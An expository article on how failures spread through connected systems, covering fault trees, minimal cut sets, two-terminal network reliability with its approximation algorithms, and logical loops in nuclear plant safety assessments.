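# How failures spread through connected systems: branches, convergence, shared consequences and feedback loops in risk analysis

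## The vocabulary of spreading failure

Failure propagation is the spread of a fault from the part of a system where it began to parts that were working. Engineers study it in power grids, nuclear plants, spacecraft and cloud computing, and lately in teams of AI agents that act on one another's output. Failures seldom spread in a single line. A failure can branch to affect several parts, reach one part by two routes, or return to where it started. Risk analysts describe these patterns using graphs, which are sets of points with lines or arrows between them.

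For example, a small online shop might have a power feed (P) that supplies two servers (A and B) and a cooling unit (K). Either server can run the shop's website (S) on its own. When the website is down, orders go out late (harm D). The cooling unit cools only the room that holds server B. A battery-powered controller (M) in the same room runs the cooling unit and overheats when the cooling stops.

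```
        +---> A --------+
        |               v
   P ---+---> B ------> S ---> D
        |     ^
        |     |
        +---> K <----> M
```

The line between K and M stands for two arrows, one in each direction.

### Arrows, and which way they point

In a propagation graph, an arrow from P to B means that a failure of P can cause a failure of B. Reversing every arrow gives the dependency graph, where an arrow from B to P means that B needs P. The two graphs contain the same information, but a reader who confuses them will look for the cause of an outage among the parts it affected.

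That mistake is easy to make because published work uses both conventions. *eIRWR* (2026), a method for finding the source of a fault among microservices (the many small programs behind a large website), draws its arrows from the service that makes a call to the service that answers it. So does *Groot* (2021), a fault-finding tool for industrial settings. A caller needs the service it calls, so these are dependency graphs, and failures spread against the arrows. In *Fault Localization in Cloud using Centrality Measures* (2021), an arrow means that one fault would trigger another, so failures spread in the direction of the arrows.

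In the shop, a failure at P can spread to A, B and K, which makes P a branch. The website S is a convergence, a point that failures can reach by two or more routes, in this case through A and through B. D is also a convergence, although only one arrow enters it, because the routes that meet at S all continue to D. S and D are shared descendants of the servers A and B because they lie downstream of both. K and M form a feedback loop, a route that leads back to its starting point. Without that loop, the drawing would be a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which has arrows but no loops. Unlike a tree, a DAG allows routes to meet again after they separate.

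P is also a common cause, because one fault there makes A and B fail together even though neither server affects the other. In a diagram, a shared descendant has the same shape as a common cause but with the arrows reversed. An analyst who misses a common cause will underestimate the chance of a joint failure, while one who misses that a descendant is shared will overestimate the harm.

Suppose a day of late orders costs the shop 10,000 euros. Three routes lead from P to D: through A and S, through B and S, and through K, B and S. Counting the loss once per route gives 30,000 euros, but the shop loses only 10,000 because the orders can be late only once. Counting each affected part once, instead of counting routes, avoids this error. *Towards Logical Architecture and Formal Analysis of Dependencies Between Services* (2014) does this with an "impact number", the number of services that a failure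 affects, including the one that failed. P has an impact number of 7 and D has an impact number of 1, however many routes run between them.

The opposite error can be far larger. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, written for NASA (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), gives the example of three redundant components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. If 1 percent of failures have a cause that disables all three, an assumption known as the beta-factor model, the chance is 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times as high. The handbook calls top-level probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious", because the analyst has generally missed more likely ways to fail. It uses "common cause failure" only for shared causes that the model leaves out, such as a manufacturing flaw or a botched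 maintenance job. A shared power feed that the model includes is treated as an ordinary dependency. For graphs, it is more useful to let the term cover both kinds of shared cause.

So far an arrow only means that a failure can cross. A transmission probability gives how often it does, so a value of 0.3 on the arrow from K to B would mean that server B overheats in three of ten cooling failures. *eIRWR* assigns a probability to the part instead of the arrow. This is the probability that a service contains a failure, or keeps it from spreading, for example with a timeout or a fallback response. A service that contains its fault protects all its neighbours at once, which separate probabilities on each arrow do not capture.

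The reproduction number is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If each of the three arrows out of P had a transmission probability of 0.5, a power failure would directly cause 1.5 others on average. The number for the whole shop could be calculated from a logbook. If 12 of 20 recorded failures began on their own and 8 resulted directly from another failure, the reproduction number would be 8/20, or 0.4. The spread tends to die out if the number is below 1, but can keep growing if it is above 1, until too few working parts remain to sustain it.

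### How a part responds to failed neighbours

A part can fail from a fault of its own or from a fault upstream. *Availability Analysis of Redundant and Replicated Cloud Services with Bayesian Networks* (2023) begins its model of a component with this distinction. The arrows between parts don't show how many upstream failures it takes to make a part fail.

Server B goes down if either the power or the cooling fails. The website goes down only when all the servers have failed. Under this rule, a failure of A affects neither S nor D as long as B is running, whereas tracing the arrows alone would count both as affected.

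An intermediate rule between these extremes is that a part fails once k of its n neighbours have failed. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a cooling system that needs two of its three pumps, so it fails when two pumps fail. In general, a part that needs m of its n suppliers fails once n − m + 1 of them have failed. A system that needs three of its four pumps therefore also fails when two pumps fail.

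The words "and" and "or" are easy to misread because they swap places when an author describes how a system works instead of how it fails. In *A Graph-based Framework for Complex System Simulating and Diagnosis with Automatic Reconfiguration* (2023), an AND edge means that a component needs all its predecessors to function. The failure of any one predecessor therefore stops the component, so a description of failures would use OR for the same relationship.

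Under the last rule, a part fails when its load exceeds its capacity. Suppose servers A and B can each handle up to 100 requests a second, and each carries 60. If A fails, its traffic moves to B, which now faces 120 and fails too. If each carried 45, B would face 90 and keep working. So there is an arrow from A to B during busy hours but not at night, and the drawing does not show it. According to Dobson in *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, the characteristic feature of a cascade is that each failure weakens the system and makes further failures more likely.

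### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

Engineers often write the response rules down as a fault tree, a diagram that starts from one unwanted event and works back to its causes. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) traces the method to 1961 and a missile launch control system. The unwanted event is called the top event. The basic events at the bottom are faults that the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the basic events to the top event. An OR gate passes a failure on if at least one of its inputs has failed, and an AND gate does so only if all of them have.

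A minimal cut set is a set of faults that together make a system fail, with no superfluous fault among them. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) illustrates this with the "fish doorbell" of Utrecht. An underwater camera films fish waiting at a lock. People watching online can ring for the lock operator, who can also watch the camera. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to act. Five combinations of these three faults keep it shut, but only two are minimal cut sets: the loss of electricity alone, and the failure of both the public and the operator to act.

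For the shop, the top event is that the website is down. We assume that every arrow is certain to transmit failure, and we leave out the website's own faults. The letters p, a, b, k and m stand for faults that begin in the corresponding parts. An AND gate joins "A fails" and "B fails". A fails from a or p. B fails from b or p, or because the cooling has failed, which can result from k, m or p. Multiplying this out gives four minimal cut sets: {p}, {a, b}, {a, k} and {a, m}. The set {a, p} also brings the website down, but it isn't minimal because p alone is enough.

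The fault p now appears in three places in the diagram. If we merge the three copies, several arrows leave a single point and meet again higher up, so the "tree" is really a DAG. *Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (2023) notes that a fault tree is not necessarily a tree, because gates may share children. Caltais and colleagues call the two kinds tree-shaped and DAG-shaped. Their arrows run from cause to effect, so the root, or top event, is the node that no arrow leaves. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* by Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013), a survey of similar diagrams in computer security, the root is instead the node that no arrow enters.

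Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that if a repeated event is given two names, an AND gate will treat a single failure as two. Suppose the power feed has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If an analyst enters it as "feed to A" under one server and "feed to B" under the other, the software will multiply the two probabilities and report one in a million. Under an OR gate, the event is counted twice, so the calculated probability is too high.

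### Why analysts cut, and what a cut costs

Listing every route by hand works for seven parts but soon becomes impractical as the system grows. P, A, B and S form a diamond, a fork whose branches rejoin. Diamonds can be chained so that the bottom of one is the top of the next. The first has four parts and two routes. Each further diamond adds three parts and doubles the number of routes, so k diamonds have 3k + 1 parts and 2ᵏ routes. Ten diamonds have 31 parts and 1,024 routes, and twenty have only 61 parts but 1,048,576 routes.

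Even then, an analyst can easily check whether a failure at the top can reach the bottom by marking the first part and following each arrow once; twenty diamonds have only 80 arrows. It is harder to list routes or combinations of faults, or to calculate exact probabilities. Kordy and colleagues report that most analyses of trees take time proportional to the number of nodes, that analyses of DAGs can in theory take time that grows exponentially, and that models with cycles risk a "state space explosion". Stamatelatos and colleagues report fault trees with more than a million minimal cut sets. They also describe binary decision diagrams, which split the failures into combinations that cannot occur together and so give an exact probability without a list of cut sets.

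Many analysts instead leave out part of the analysis, in two ways that should have separate names. Numerical truncation discards combinations of faults whose probability falls below a chosen limit; the NASA handbook gives 10⁻¹² as an example. Jahanian analyzes a safety system of three sensors, a logic solver, a relay and two valves, which has seven minimal cut sets and a total failure probability of 4.497 × 10⁻⁵. Simultaneous failure of both valves accounts for 4.29 × 10⁻⁵ of that. The three cut sets that involve the relay each have a probability below 10⁻⁹, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ would remove all three and lower the total by about one part in 40,000.

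Fault tree software can put a bound on the error from this kind of cut, at least within the model, and an analyst who finds the bound too wide can lower the limit and run the analysis again. But the bound is only as good as the probabilities behind it. If the chance of three redundant components all failing is estimated at one in a billion, that combination may fall below the limit, even though accounting for a common cause would raise the estimate to 1 in 100,000, well above the limit.

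Structural truncation removes a return arrow, a repeated part or everything beyond a chosen depth so that the analysis can finish. *Groot* limits its first graph to services within two steps of the one that raised the alert, and extends it later if events point further out. In the shop example, a graph that starts from the late orders and has the same limit includes the website and both servers but leaves out the power feed, which is three steps away. The effect of truncation on the results depends on what was removed, which the analyst has not examined.

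Every analysis has to decide where the system under study ends. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the American nuclear regulator's manual, uses a telephone as an example. If the bell is too quiet, the system can end at the telephone itself, but if there is static on the line, it has to extend much further. Analysts must also choose how finely to divide the parts. The NASA handbook favors less detail, provided the tree still goes deep enough to expose shared power, cooling and other dependencies. A valve can be divided into more than a hundred pieces, most of them without failure data, and the handbook reports that fault trees are too deep more often than too shallow.

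Structural cuts cause the largest errors when they break loops. If the shop's faults are independent, with probabilities of 0.001 for p, 0.01 each for a, b and k, and 0.1 for the unreliable controller, m, the website's chance of failure is 0.00218. (The cut sets' probabilities add up to 0.0022, slightly more, because a sum counts overlapping cases twice.) Deleting the arrow from M to K to remove the loop lowers the result to 0.00120, a drop of 45 percent. This deletion eliminates the cut set {a, m}, which was as probable as a power failure, so no sensible numerical limit would have excluded it.

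Stamatelatos and colleagues cut loops more carefully than that. They draw a separate tree for each system in the loop and include the other system's internal faults, but not the signal that returns around the loop. This loses nothing for K and M, because "the cooling failed because the controller failed because the cooling failed" contains no new starting fault. But the handbook extends the rule to any number of systems, where, read literally, it can miss faults. In a ring where X affects Y, Y affects Z and Z affects X, the tree for X would hold only the internal faults of X and Z, omitting any fault that starts in Y and reaches X through Z.

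### Folding a loop into one node

We can remove the loops from a graph without deleting an arrow by grouping its parts into strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a set of parts that can all reach one another, made as large as possible. K and M can reach each other, so they form one component, and each of the other five parts is a component by itself. If we treat K and M as a single node, the arrow from P to K ends at that node, the arrow from K to B starts there, and the two arrows between K and M stay inside it. The resulting six nodes form a DAG.

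This works for any graph. If a loop still ran through two boxes, the parts in each could reach the parts in the other, so they would already have been in the same box. An analyst can then work through the boxes from upstream to downstream, finishing each one before its result is needed.

The analyst still has to solve the loop inside the box. Suppose the power is on and neither K nor M has a fault of its own. If both are working, the rules leave them working, but if both have stopped, they stay stopped, since the cooling needs its controller and the controller needs a cool room. Both outcomes are fixed points, which are assignments of states that don't change when every part's rule is applied again. Caltais and colleagues note that work on causal models usually keeps to acyclic ones because these guarantee a single solution. A model with a loop may have several, so the analyst needs a reason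 to pick one. For parts that are either working or failed, a common choice is to start with everything working, add the known faults and apply the rules until nothing changes.

Folding helps less as the largest box grows. If the shop's owner could switch the power feed remotely through the website, an arrow would run from S back to P. Six of the seven parts could then reach one another, and only the late orders would remain outside the box.

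## A five-link network: several routes to one target

In the shop's fault tree, every arrow always transmitted failure. If arrows transmit failure only some of the time, an analyst has to calculate the probability that a failure reaches a given part, which depends on how the routes to that part overlap. In the bridge network, a standard example, a failure starts at a source, s, and can reach a target, t, through two middle parts, a and b.

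```
         a
       / | \
      s  |  t
       \ | /
         b
```

Each of the five links independently passes a failure with probability p. A link is open if it would pass the failure and closed otherwise. The target fails if the failure reaches it by any route. A failure can cross the middle link in either direction, so the propagation graph has arrows from a to b and from b to a, which form a loop.

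Engineers call this problem two-terminal network reliability. The name comes from communication networks, where an open link is a working cable and the reliability is the chance that s can still reach t. For a spreading failure, the same number is the chance that the harm reaches t, so a high reliability is undesirable. *Estimation of Small s-t Reliabilities in Acyclic Networks* (Laumanns and Zenklusen, 2018) applies the same idea to disease, where a path from s to t represents an infection spreading from s to t.

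### The exact answer and four wrong ones

The middle link causes the difficulty, so it helps to treat its open and closed states separately. If it is closed, only two routes remain, s-a-t and s-b-t, which share no links. Each is open with probability p², so at least one is open with probability 1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴.

If the middle link is open, a failure at either middle part reaches the other, so a and b behave as one part. The failure then needs at least one of the two links out of s and at least one of the two links into t. Each pair provides this with probability 2p − p², and both pairs do so with probability (2p − p²)², or 4p² − 4p³ + p⁴. Weighting the two cases by the chance of each gives

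(1 − p)(2p² − p⁴) + p(4p² − 4p³ + p⁴) = 2p² + 2p³ − 5p⁴ + 2p⁵.

The table compares this result with four shortcuts.

| p | Exact | Sum over routes | Routes treated as independent | Middle link removed | a and b merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0215 | 0.0220 | 0.0219 | 0.0199 | 0.0361 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.569 | 0.438 | 0.563 |
| 0.9 | 0.978 | 3.078 | 0.997 | 0.964 | 0.980 |

The sum over routes adds the probabilities that each of the four routes is open: p² each for s-a-t and s-b-t, and p³ each for s-a-b-t and s-b-a-t. Laumanns and Zenklusen point out that this sum is the average number of open routes. At p = 0.9 it is 3.078, which is too large to be a probability. At p = 0.1 two routes are seldom open together, so the sum is almost the same as the probability that at least one is open.

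The next shortcut treats the four routes as independent and calculates the chance that at least one is open. They aren't independent, because s-a-t and s-a-b-t both use the link s-a. If s-a-t is open, the longer route needs only its other two links, so its chance of being open rises from p³ to p². At p = 0.9, the shortcut gives a 0.997 chance that the failure arrives, close to the true figure of 0.978. But it understates the chance that the failure never arrives by a factor of about eight, giving 0.27 percent instead of 2.15 percent.

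Removing the middle link is a structural truncation, and it always gives too low a result. It leaves out the chance that the failure reaches the target only through the middle link, which is 2p³(1 − p)². This is 12.5 percent of the exact answer at p = 0.5 but only 1.5 percent at p = 0.9, where the failure usually has another route. Removing only the arrow from b to a would make the graph a DAG and reduce the result by half as much.

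Merging a and b errs in the other direction. An analyst may fold them into one node because they form a strongly connected component, but this assumes that the middle link is always open. At p = 0.1, the result is 68 percent too high. The exact answer must lie between the two results, so they are still useful together.

### Inclusion-exclusion, decision diagrams and sampling

Inclusion-exclusion corrects the sum over routes, 2p² + 2p³, for overlaps between them. Each correction term counts a shared link only once. The method first subtracts the chance that both routes are open for each pair of routes. Five of the six pairs use four links and the sixth uses all five, so this removes 5p⁴ + p⁵. That subtracts too much when three or more routes are open, so the method adds back 4p⁵ for the four sets of three routes, then subtracts p⁵ for the set of all four. The total is the same polynomial as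 before.

Stopping the sum early gives totals that are alternately too high and too low. At p = 0.1 the first two totals, 0.0220 and 0.0215, are already close. At p = 0.9 the running totals are 3.078, −0.793, 1.569 and finally 0.978, so only the last is useful.

The bridge needs 15 terms, and a network with r routes needs 2ʳ − 1. For the chain of ten diamonds, which has 1,024 routes, the number of terms has 309 digits. But a network with many routes can still be easy to analyze by another method. In this chain, a failure has to cross every diamond in turn, so its chance of reaching the end is (2p² − p⁴)¹⁰, or 0.69 at p = 0.9.

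A binary decision diagram treats every link, in a fixed order, the way we treated the middle link. Suppose the order is s-a, s-b, a-b, a-t, b-t. A full tree of open-or-closed decisions would have 31 decision points, but many of them duplicate others. For instance, once a and b have both failed, the outcome depends only on whether a-t or b-t is open, not on how a and b failed. Merging the duplicates leaves eight decision points.

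The calculation then works backwards from the target. With p = 0.5, t fails with probability 0.75 if a and b have both failed. If only a has failed, the probability is 0.75 when the middle link is open and 0.5 when it is closed, since only a-t can then pass the failure on. These cases are equally likely, so the average is 0.625, and the same holds if only b has failed. The probability that t fails is therefore (0.75 + 0.625)/2 = 0.6875 when s-a is open and (0.625 + 0)/2 = 0.3125 when it is closed. The average of those two is 0.5, the exact answer.

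The method works just as well if every link has its own probability. Its weakness is the size of the diagram, which depends on the order of the links and can grow exponentially in a large, densely linked network.

Sampling can estimate the probability that a failure at s reaches t, and it needs neither the list of routes nor the diagram. A computer sets each link to open or closed at random, then marks every part that the failure can reach from s. It repeats this many times, and the share of runs in which t is marked is the estimate. Loops need no special treatment, such as repeatedly updating the probabilities around them, because an arrow back to a marked part marks nothing new.

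For the same reason, an analyst doesn't have to decide whether the two directions of the middle link open together or separately. Michael Ball proved in 1980 that replacing every two-way link with two independent arrows of the same probability leaves the two-terminal reliability unchanged. This holds on the bridge because if the failure reaches a before b, only the arrow from a to b can matter, and if it reaches b first, only the arrow from b to a can.

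Plain sampling needs many draws when arrival is rare, because most draws never reach t. Laumanns and Zenklusen give a number of draws that is always sufficient, which grows in proportion to one divided by the reliability. For a relative error of at most 10 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, their formula gives about 4,400 draws for the bridge at p = 0.5 and 101,000 at p = 0.1. If the reliability were one in a million, it would give 2.2 billion.

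For DAGs, they adapt a method by Richard Karp and Michael Luby in which the failure reaches the target in every draw. The program picks one route, with probability proportional to the route's own, and opens all its links. It then draws the remaining links at random and counts the open routes. If three are open, the program could have produced the same pattern by picking any of them, so the draw counts as one third. The average of these fractions, multiplied by the sum of the routes' probabilities, estimates the reliability. Laumanns and Zenklusen ran the method on random networks with up to a million parts. They expect it to be faster than plain sampling when that sum is far below 1, and slower when it is far above 1.

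### How hard the exact calculation is

At p = 0.5, all 32 patterns of open and closed links in the bridge are equally likely. The source can reach the target in 16 of them, so the reliability is 16/32. Calculating reliability this way means counting patterns, and each additional link doubles their number.

In 1979 Leslie Valiant defined a class of counting problems called #P ("sharp P"). Two-terminal reliability was one of the first thirteen problems he listed as #P-complete. If an exact method could solve even one #P-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grew no faster than some fixed power of the input size, then every problem in #P could be solved in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

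Converging routes make the exact calculation hard even without loops. Provan and Ball showed in 1983 that the problem is still #P-complete on DAGs, and Provan showed in 1986 that this holds even if the graph can be drawn without crossings and no part has more than three links. An analyst who deletes return arrows to get a DAG changes the answer and still faces a #P-complete problem.

The remaining option is approximation, usually with a fully polynomial-time randomized approximation scheme, or FPRAS. The user chooses a relative error, say 1 percent, and the algorithm must return a result within that error at least three times out of four. Its running time must be polynomial in the size of the network and in one divided by the error. Taking the median of enough runs makes a larger error as unlikely as the user wants. Plain sampling doesn't qualify, because a reliability can shrink exponentially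 as a network grows.

*An FPRAS for Two Terminal Reliability in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Feng and Guo, 2023) gives such a scheme for DAGs. The scheme orders the parts so that every arrow points forward, then works back from the target, t. For each part, it keeps an estimate of the chance that the part reaches t and a stock of random link patterns in which it does. A part with several successors can reach t through any of them, and these cases overlap just as routes do. The scheme combines them with the method of Karp and Luby, so that each pattern counts once.

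Feng and Guo credit an earlier, more general result from 2021, when Marcelo Arenas and colleagues proved that every problem in the class SpanL has an FPRAS. Arenas later pointed out to Feng and Guo that the DAG problem belongs to this class when every link has probability one half. Antoine Amarilli, Timothy van Bremen and Kuldeep Meel found another scheme for DAGs at the same time as Feng and Guo, by translating the network into an automaton. Feng and Guo's direct method is much faster than the translation but still slow. With n parts and m links, its running time grows as n⁶m⁸ if the error isn't too small. For the ten diamonds, with 31 parts and 40 links, that is about 6 × 10²¹ before constants and logarithms.

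### Restarting a search from a saved state

A method that works back from the target needs to put the parts in order, which a loop makes impossible. On the bridge, the estimate for a would need the estimate for b, which would need the estimate for a. *Approximating two-terminal network reliability* (Feng, Fu and Guo, August 2026) gives an approximation scheme for all networks, directed or undirected, including those with loops.

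Their first version starts with every link certain to be open, so every part is certain to be reached. It then lowers the probabilities in small steps. No part's chance of being reached falls by more than a quarter in one step, so the estimates from each step are good enough to guide the sampling in the next.

In a revised version, Feng and colleagues replaced this with a faster algorithm that works outward from the source, s. A search draws an arrow's state only when it reaches that arrow. Before the search continues from a part u, the algorithm saves a snapshot consisting of u and the parts discovered so far. The search hasn't yet drawn the states of the arrows leaving u, so a later search can start from the snapshot and draw them afresh, exactly as if it had come all the way from s. The algorithm needs to cross a difficult stretch of a route only once and can then reuse the result many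 times.

The simplest form of the algorithm handles one new part per round. For each finished part, it keeps a pool of snapshots and an estimate of the chance that the failure reaches that part. It repeatedly picks a finished part and one of its snapshots, then restarts the search on the condition that at least one arrow from that part to an unfinished part is open. It discards restarts that reach the new part through another finished part, because restarts from that other part already cover those cases. The share of successful restarts gives the estimate for the new part, and the states in which they reached it become its pool.

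On the bridge at p = 0.1, the first round might estimate the chance of reaching a. At least one of the two links out of s is open with probability 0.19. When this happens, 57.4 percent of searches reach a, either directly or through b, so the estimate is 0.19 × 0.574, or 0.109. By symmetry, the chance of reaching b is the same.

In the last round, the algorithm restarts from a or b on the condition that the link from there to t is open. These restarts have a combined weight of 0.1 × (0.109 + 0.109) = 0.0218. With accurate pools, 98.7 percent of them yield a new record at t, which gives the exact answer of 0.0215. The other 1.3 percent correct for cases in which the failure reaches t from both middle parts and would otherwise count twice. With plain sampling, only 2.2 percent of draws reach t.

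This doesn't depend on the bridge being small. The algorithm always continues along the arrow that a failure is most likely to cross next. Feng and colleagues prove that with this rule, on average at least one restart in m succeeds, however rare the arrival is.

The full version handles a layer of parts in each round. A short pilot run finds the parts that restarts reach often, and a fresh set of restarts then produces the estimates. Reusing the pilot's samples would push the estimates up, because the algorithm chose those parts for appearing often in them. For a relative error ε, the running time grows roughly as m + n(n + P)/ε², where P is the average number of open links. For the ten diamonds at p = 0.5 and a 10 percent error, that is about 160,000 before constants and logarithms. These are proved limits on growth, and the constants are large, so they don't show how the algorithm would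 perform on a real system.

Feng and colleagues report that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the first version of the algorithm on its own, and that they then simplified it. GPT-6 Astra models were heavily involved in the faster version, but the authors suggested the search-based approach and wrote the proofs.

A failure analyst may also want the chance that one fault reaches every other part of the system. *An FPRAS for Counting Common Bases of Two Matroids* (Chen and Liu, 2026) gives a scheme for approximating this chance on directed networks, and another for the chance that several routes with no part in common are open between two groups of parts. Its general method is much slower, with a running time that grows as the thirteenth power of the problem's size, though Chen and Liu did not try to optimize it.

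### Arrival is easier to estimate than containment

These schemes approximate the chance that a failure arrives. The chance that the network contains the failure is one minus that probability, but a small relative error in one can be a large relative error in the other. On the bridge at p = 0.9, an estimate within 1 percent of the true arrival probability lies between 0.969 and 0.988. The resulting chance of containment lies between 0.012 and 0.031 (the true value is 0.0215). If the true chance of containment were one in a million, an arrival estimate with the same relative accuracy would be almost useless for calculating it.

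No better algorithm is likely to remove this limit. Feng and Guo proved that approximating the chance of containment with small relative error is #BIS-hard on DAGs, and Feng and colleagues extended this to undirected networks. #BIS is the problem of counting independent sets in a bipartite graph, which has two groups of points and lines only between the groups. An independent set is a set of points with no line between any two of them. An efficient approximation for containment would yield one for #BIS, and researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, that none exists. #BIS isn't known to be as hard to approximate as the hardest problems in NP, and Feng and colleagues consider it plausible that containment is no harder than #BIS.

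The connection involves cuts, which are sets of links that separate s from t when all of them are closed. If links are nearly always open, then when containment does happen, the closed links almost always form one of the smallest cuts, so the probability of containment depends on the number of smallest cuts. Provan and Ball had shown how to turn any bipartite graph into a network whose smallest cuts match the graph's independent sets one for one.

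This asymmetry is not visible in the bridge because swapping the labels of the links s-b and a-t turns its four routes into its four minimal cuts, a symmetry most networks lack. The chance of containment at p = 0.9 therefore equals the chance of arrival at p = 0.1, and an analyst can calculate either with the same formula.

The asymmetry also depends on the question. If the question is whether all parts of an undirected network stay connected, the chance that they do and the chance that they don't can both be approximated efficiently. David Karger found a method for the chance that the network breaks apart, and *A Polynomial-Time Approximation Algorithm for All-Terminal Network Reliability* (Guo and Jerrum, 2017) gives one for the chance that it stays connected.

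In work on spreading failures, the probability that matters is usually one that is tractable to estimate. In a well-designed system, a local fault seldom reaches a critical part, and the new schemes can estimate that small chance. It is harder to estimate precisely the small chance of containment in a system that lets almost everything through. Even then, plain sampling will show with little computation that the chance is below 1 percent, which may be enough for a decision. Operators of power and communication networks want s and t to stay connected, so the rare event they most need to estimate is disconnection, which is the hard case.

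### What independent links leave out

All these results assume that each link opens or closes independently. Suppose instead that every link in the bridge depends on the same input check, which misses 10 percent of faults, and that a missed fault crosses every link while a caught one crosses none. Each link still passes a failure 10 percent of the time, but the chance of arrival is 0.1 instead of 0.0215. If the check missed 90 percent of faults, the chance of arrival would be 0.9 instead of 0.978. Correlation between links can therefore raise or lower the chance of arrival, and measuring each link separately would not reveal that correlation.

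Independent links can still represent some shared behavior if it is drawn into the graph. If a part sometimes stops a failure before it spreads to any neighbor, an analyst can split the part into an entrance and an exit joined by one arrow. Every route through the part then depends on that arrow. The bridge can't represent the rule for redundant servers, because one open route is enough to make its target fail, or the rule for overloaded parts, because each link has a fixed probability.

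Analysts also have to estimate the transmission probabilities, and errors in those estimates can easily affect the result more than the errors of a good algorithm. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 on every link of the bridge roughly quadruples the chance of arrival, from 0.0215 to 0.0886.

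## Nuclear plant support systems that depend on one another

A loop in an ordinary fault tree prevents the calculation from finishing, although the loop in the bridge network doesn't interfere with sampling. Nuclear engineers face this problem in probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which uses fault trees to estimate how often faults would combine to damage a reactor's core.

A plant's front-line systems, which shut down and cool the reactor, depend on support systems that provide electricity, water and compressed air. The support systems also depend on one another. At the N Reactor at the Hanford Site in Washington State, for example, a steam-driven turbine generator powered some of the equipment that helped produce its steam. *Breaking the logic loop to complete the Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Coles and Powers, 1989) describes how analysts broke many such loops so that they could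 calculate the plant's fault trees.

### Five loops among four systems

Yang, Han and Jin of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute use a simplified model of a CANDU plant, a Canadian reactor design, in *Treatment of Logical Loops in PSA for Risk Based Decision Making*. Four support systems in the model form loops: electric power (E), service water (W), cooling water (C) and instrument air (I), which is compressed air for valves and controls.

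In the equations below, a capital letter stands for the failure of a system, and the matching small letter stands for a fault in that system's own hardware. The letter b stands for the loss of the backup that keeps electric power running without service water. A plus sign means "or" and a dot means "and".

```
E = e + b·W
W = w + E + I
C = c + E + W + I
I = i + E + C
```

Losing service water therefore stops electric power only if the backup has failed too. Every other dependency is unconditional.

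Electric power, service water, cooling water and instrument air are linked by five dependency loops. Cooling water and instrument air depend on each other, as do electric power and service water. In the other three loops, a failure can spread from power to air to service water and back to power; from power to cooling water to air to service water and back to power; or from service water to cooling water to air and back to service water. All four systems therefore belong to one strongly connected component, and merging them into a single node would leave all five loops inside it.

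Fault tree software normally finds the cut sets for E by replacing each capital letter with the right-hand side of its equation until only small letters remain. After it has expanded all four systems once, it has

E = e + b·w + b·i + b·c + b·(E + W + I).

The bracket contains three systems that the software has already expanded. Expanding them again produces the same terms and another bracket, so the process never ends.

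The equations, like those for the shop's cooling loop, have more than one solution, so faster software wouldn't help. *Logical Loop Breaking Method in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jung, Yang and Ha, 2005) reduces a loop to X = u + v·X and notes that the general solution is X = u + v·G, where G can be anything. An analyst needs information from outside the equation to choose G.

### Starting with everything working

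The analyst can start with all four systems working and let the failures spread, as in the shop. Yang and colleagues call this the iteration method. Each pass substitutes the previous results into the right-hand sides of the equations. The table lists the minimal cut sets found for each system after each pass.

| Pass | Electric power | Service water | Cooling water | Instrument air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
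| 1 | e | w | c | i |
| 2 | e, b·w | e, w, i | e, w, c, i | e, c, i |
| 3 | e, b·w, b·i | e, w, c, i | e, w, c, i | e, w, c, i |
| 4 | e, b·w, b·i, b·c | e, w, c, i | e, w, c, i | e, w, c, i |

A fifth pass changes nothing. The longest chain begins with a hardware fault in the cooling water system, which stops instrument air in the second pass and service water in the third. Electric power fails in the fourth if the backup is out.

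The result for electric power is E = e + b·(w + c + i). Power fails if its own hardware fails, or if its backup is lost and any of the other three systems has a hardware fault. The other three systems are more vulnerable, since a hardware fault in any of the four systems stops all three.

This solution is the least fixed point, the one with the fewest failures. The iteration always reaches it because the equations contain only "and" and "or", so a further failure can never make another system work again. Each pass adds only failures that must follow from the existing ones, and every other solution must include those failures too. For any given set of faults, at least one more system fails in each pass until the spread ends, so four systems need at most four passes, plus one to confirm that nothing changes.

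As an invented example, suppose that faults are independent and that the power hardware has a 0.0001 chance of failing, the backup a 0.01 chance, and the hardware in each of the other three systems a 0.001 chance. The chance of losing electric power is then about 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.003, or 0.00013.

### Starting with everything failed

The same procedure can start with all four systems down. On the first pass, electric power comes back if its hardware and its backup both work, because the backup makes service water unnecessary. The other three stay down even if their hardware works. Service water needs air, air needs cooling water, and cooling water needs service water, so none of them can start before the others.

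Further passes change nothing. This is the greatest fixed point, the solution with the most failures, and it gives E = e + b. Losing the backup alone is now enough to leave the plant without power. The chance of losing power rises to about 0.0101, almost 80 times as high as before.

The least fixed point describes a running plant, where a system fails only if a fault brings it down. The greatest fixed point describes a plant starting from cold, where a system stays off until everything it needs is available. Under these equations, water and air could never start from cold because each needs the other. Real plants do start, so a model of a cold start must also include whatever starts the first system, such as a temporary air supply.

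### Standby systems and running systems

Lim, Han and Yang (2011), in *How to Avoid the Generation of Circular Logic in a FTA*, make the same distinction for individual loops rather than a whole plant. They too reduce a loop to an equation with X on both sides. If system X is running when the trouble starts, they replace the X on the right with "false" (not failed), which leaves u. If X is on standby, they replace it with "true", which leaves u + v. The results u and u + v are the equation's least and greatest fixed points.

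In the standby example, a generator starts either by hand or on an automatic signal. The signal equipment can draw on a separate electricity source or on the generator itself. The generator can't power its own starting signal before it starts, so it stays off if both the manual control and the separate source fail. In the example where the generator is already running, it powers an external cooler that helps keep it from overheating, so losing the separate source does no harm.

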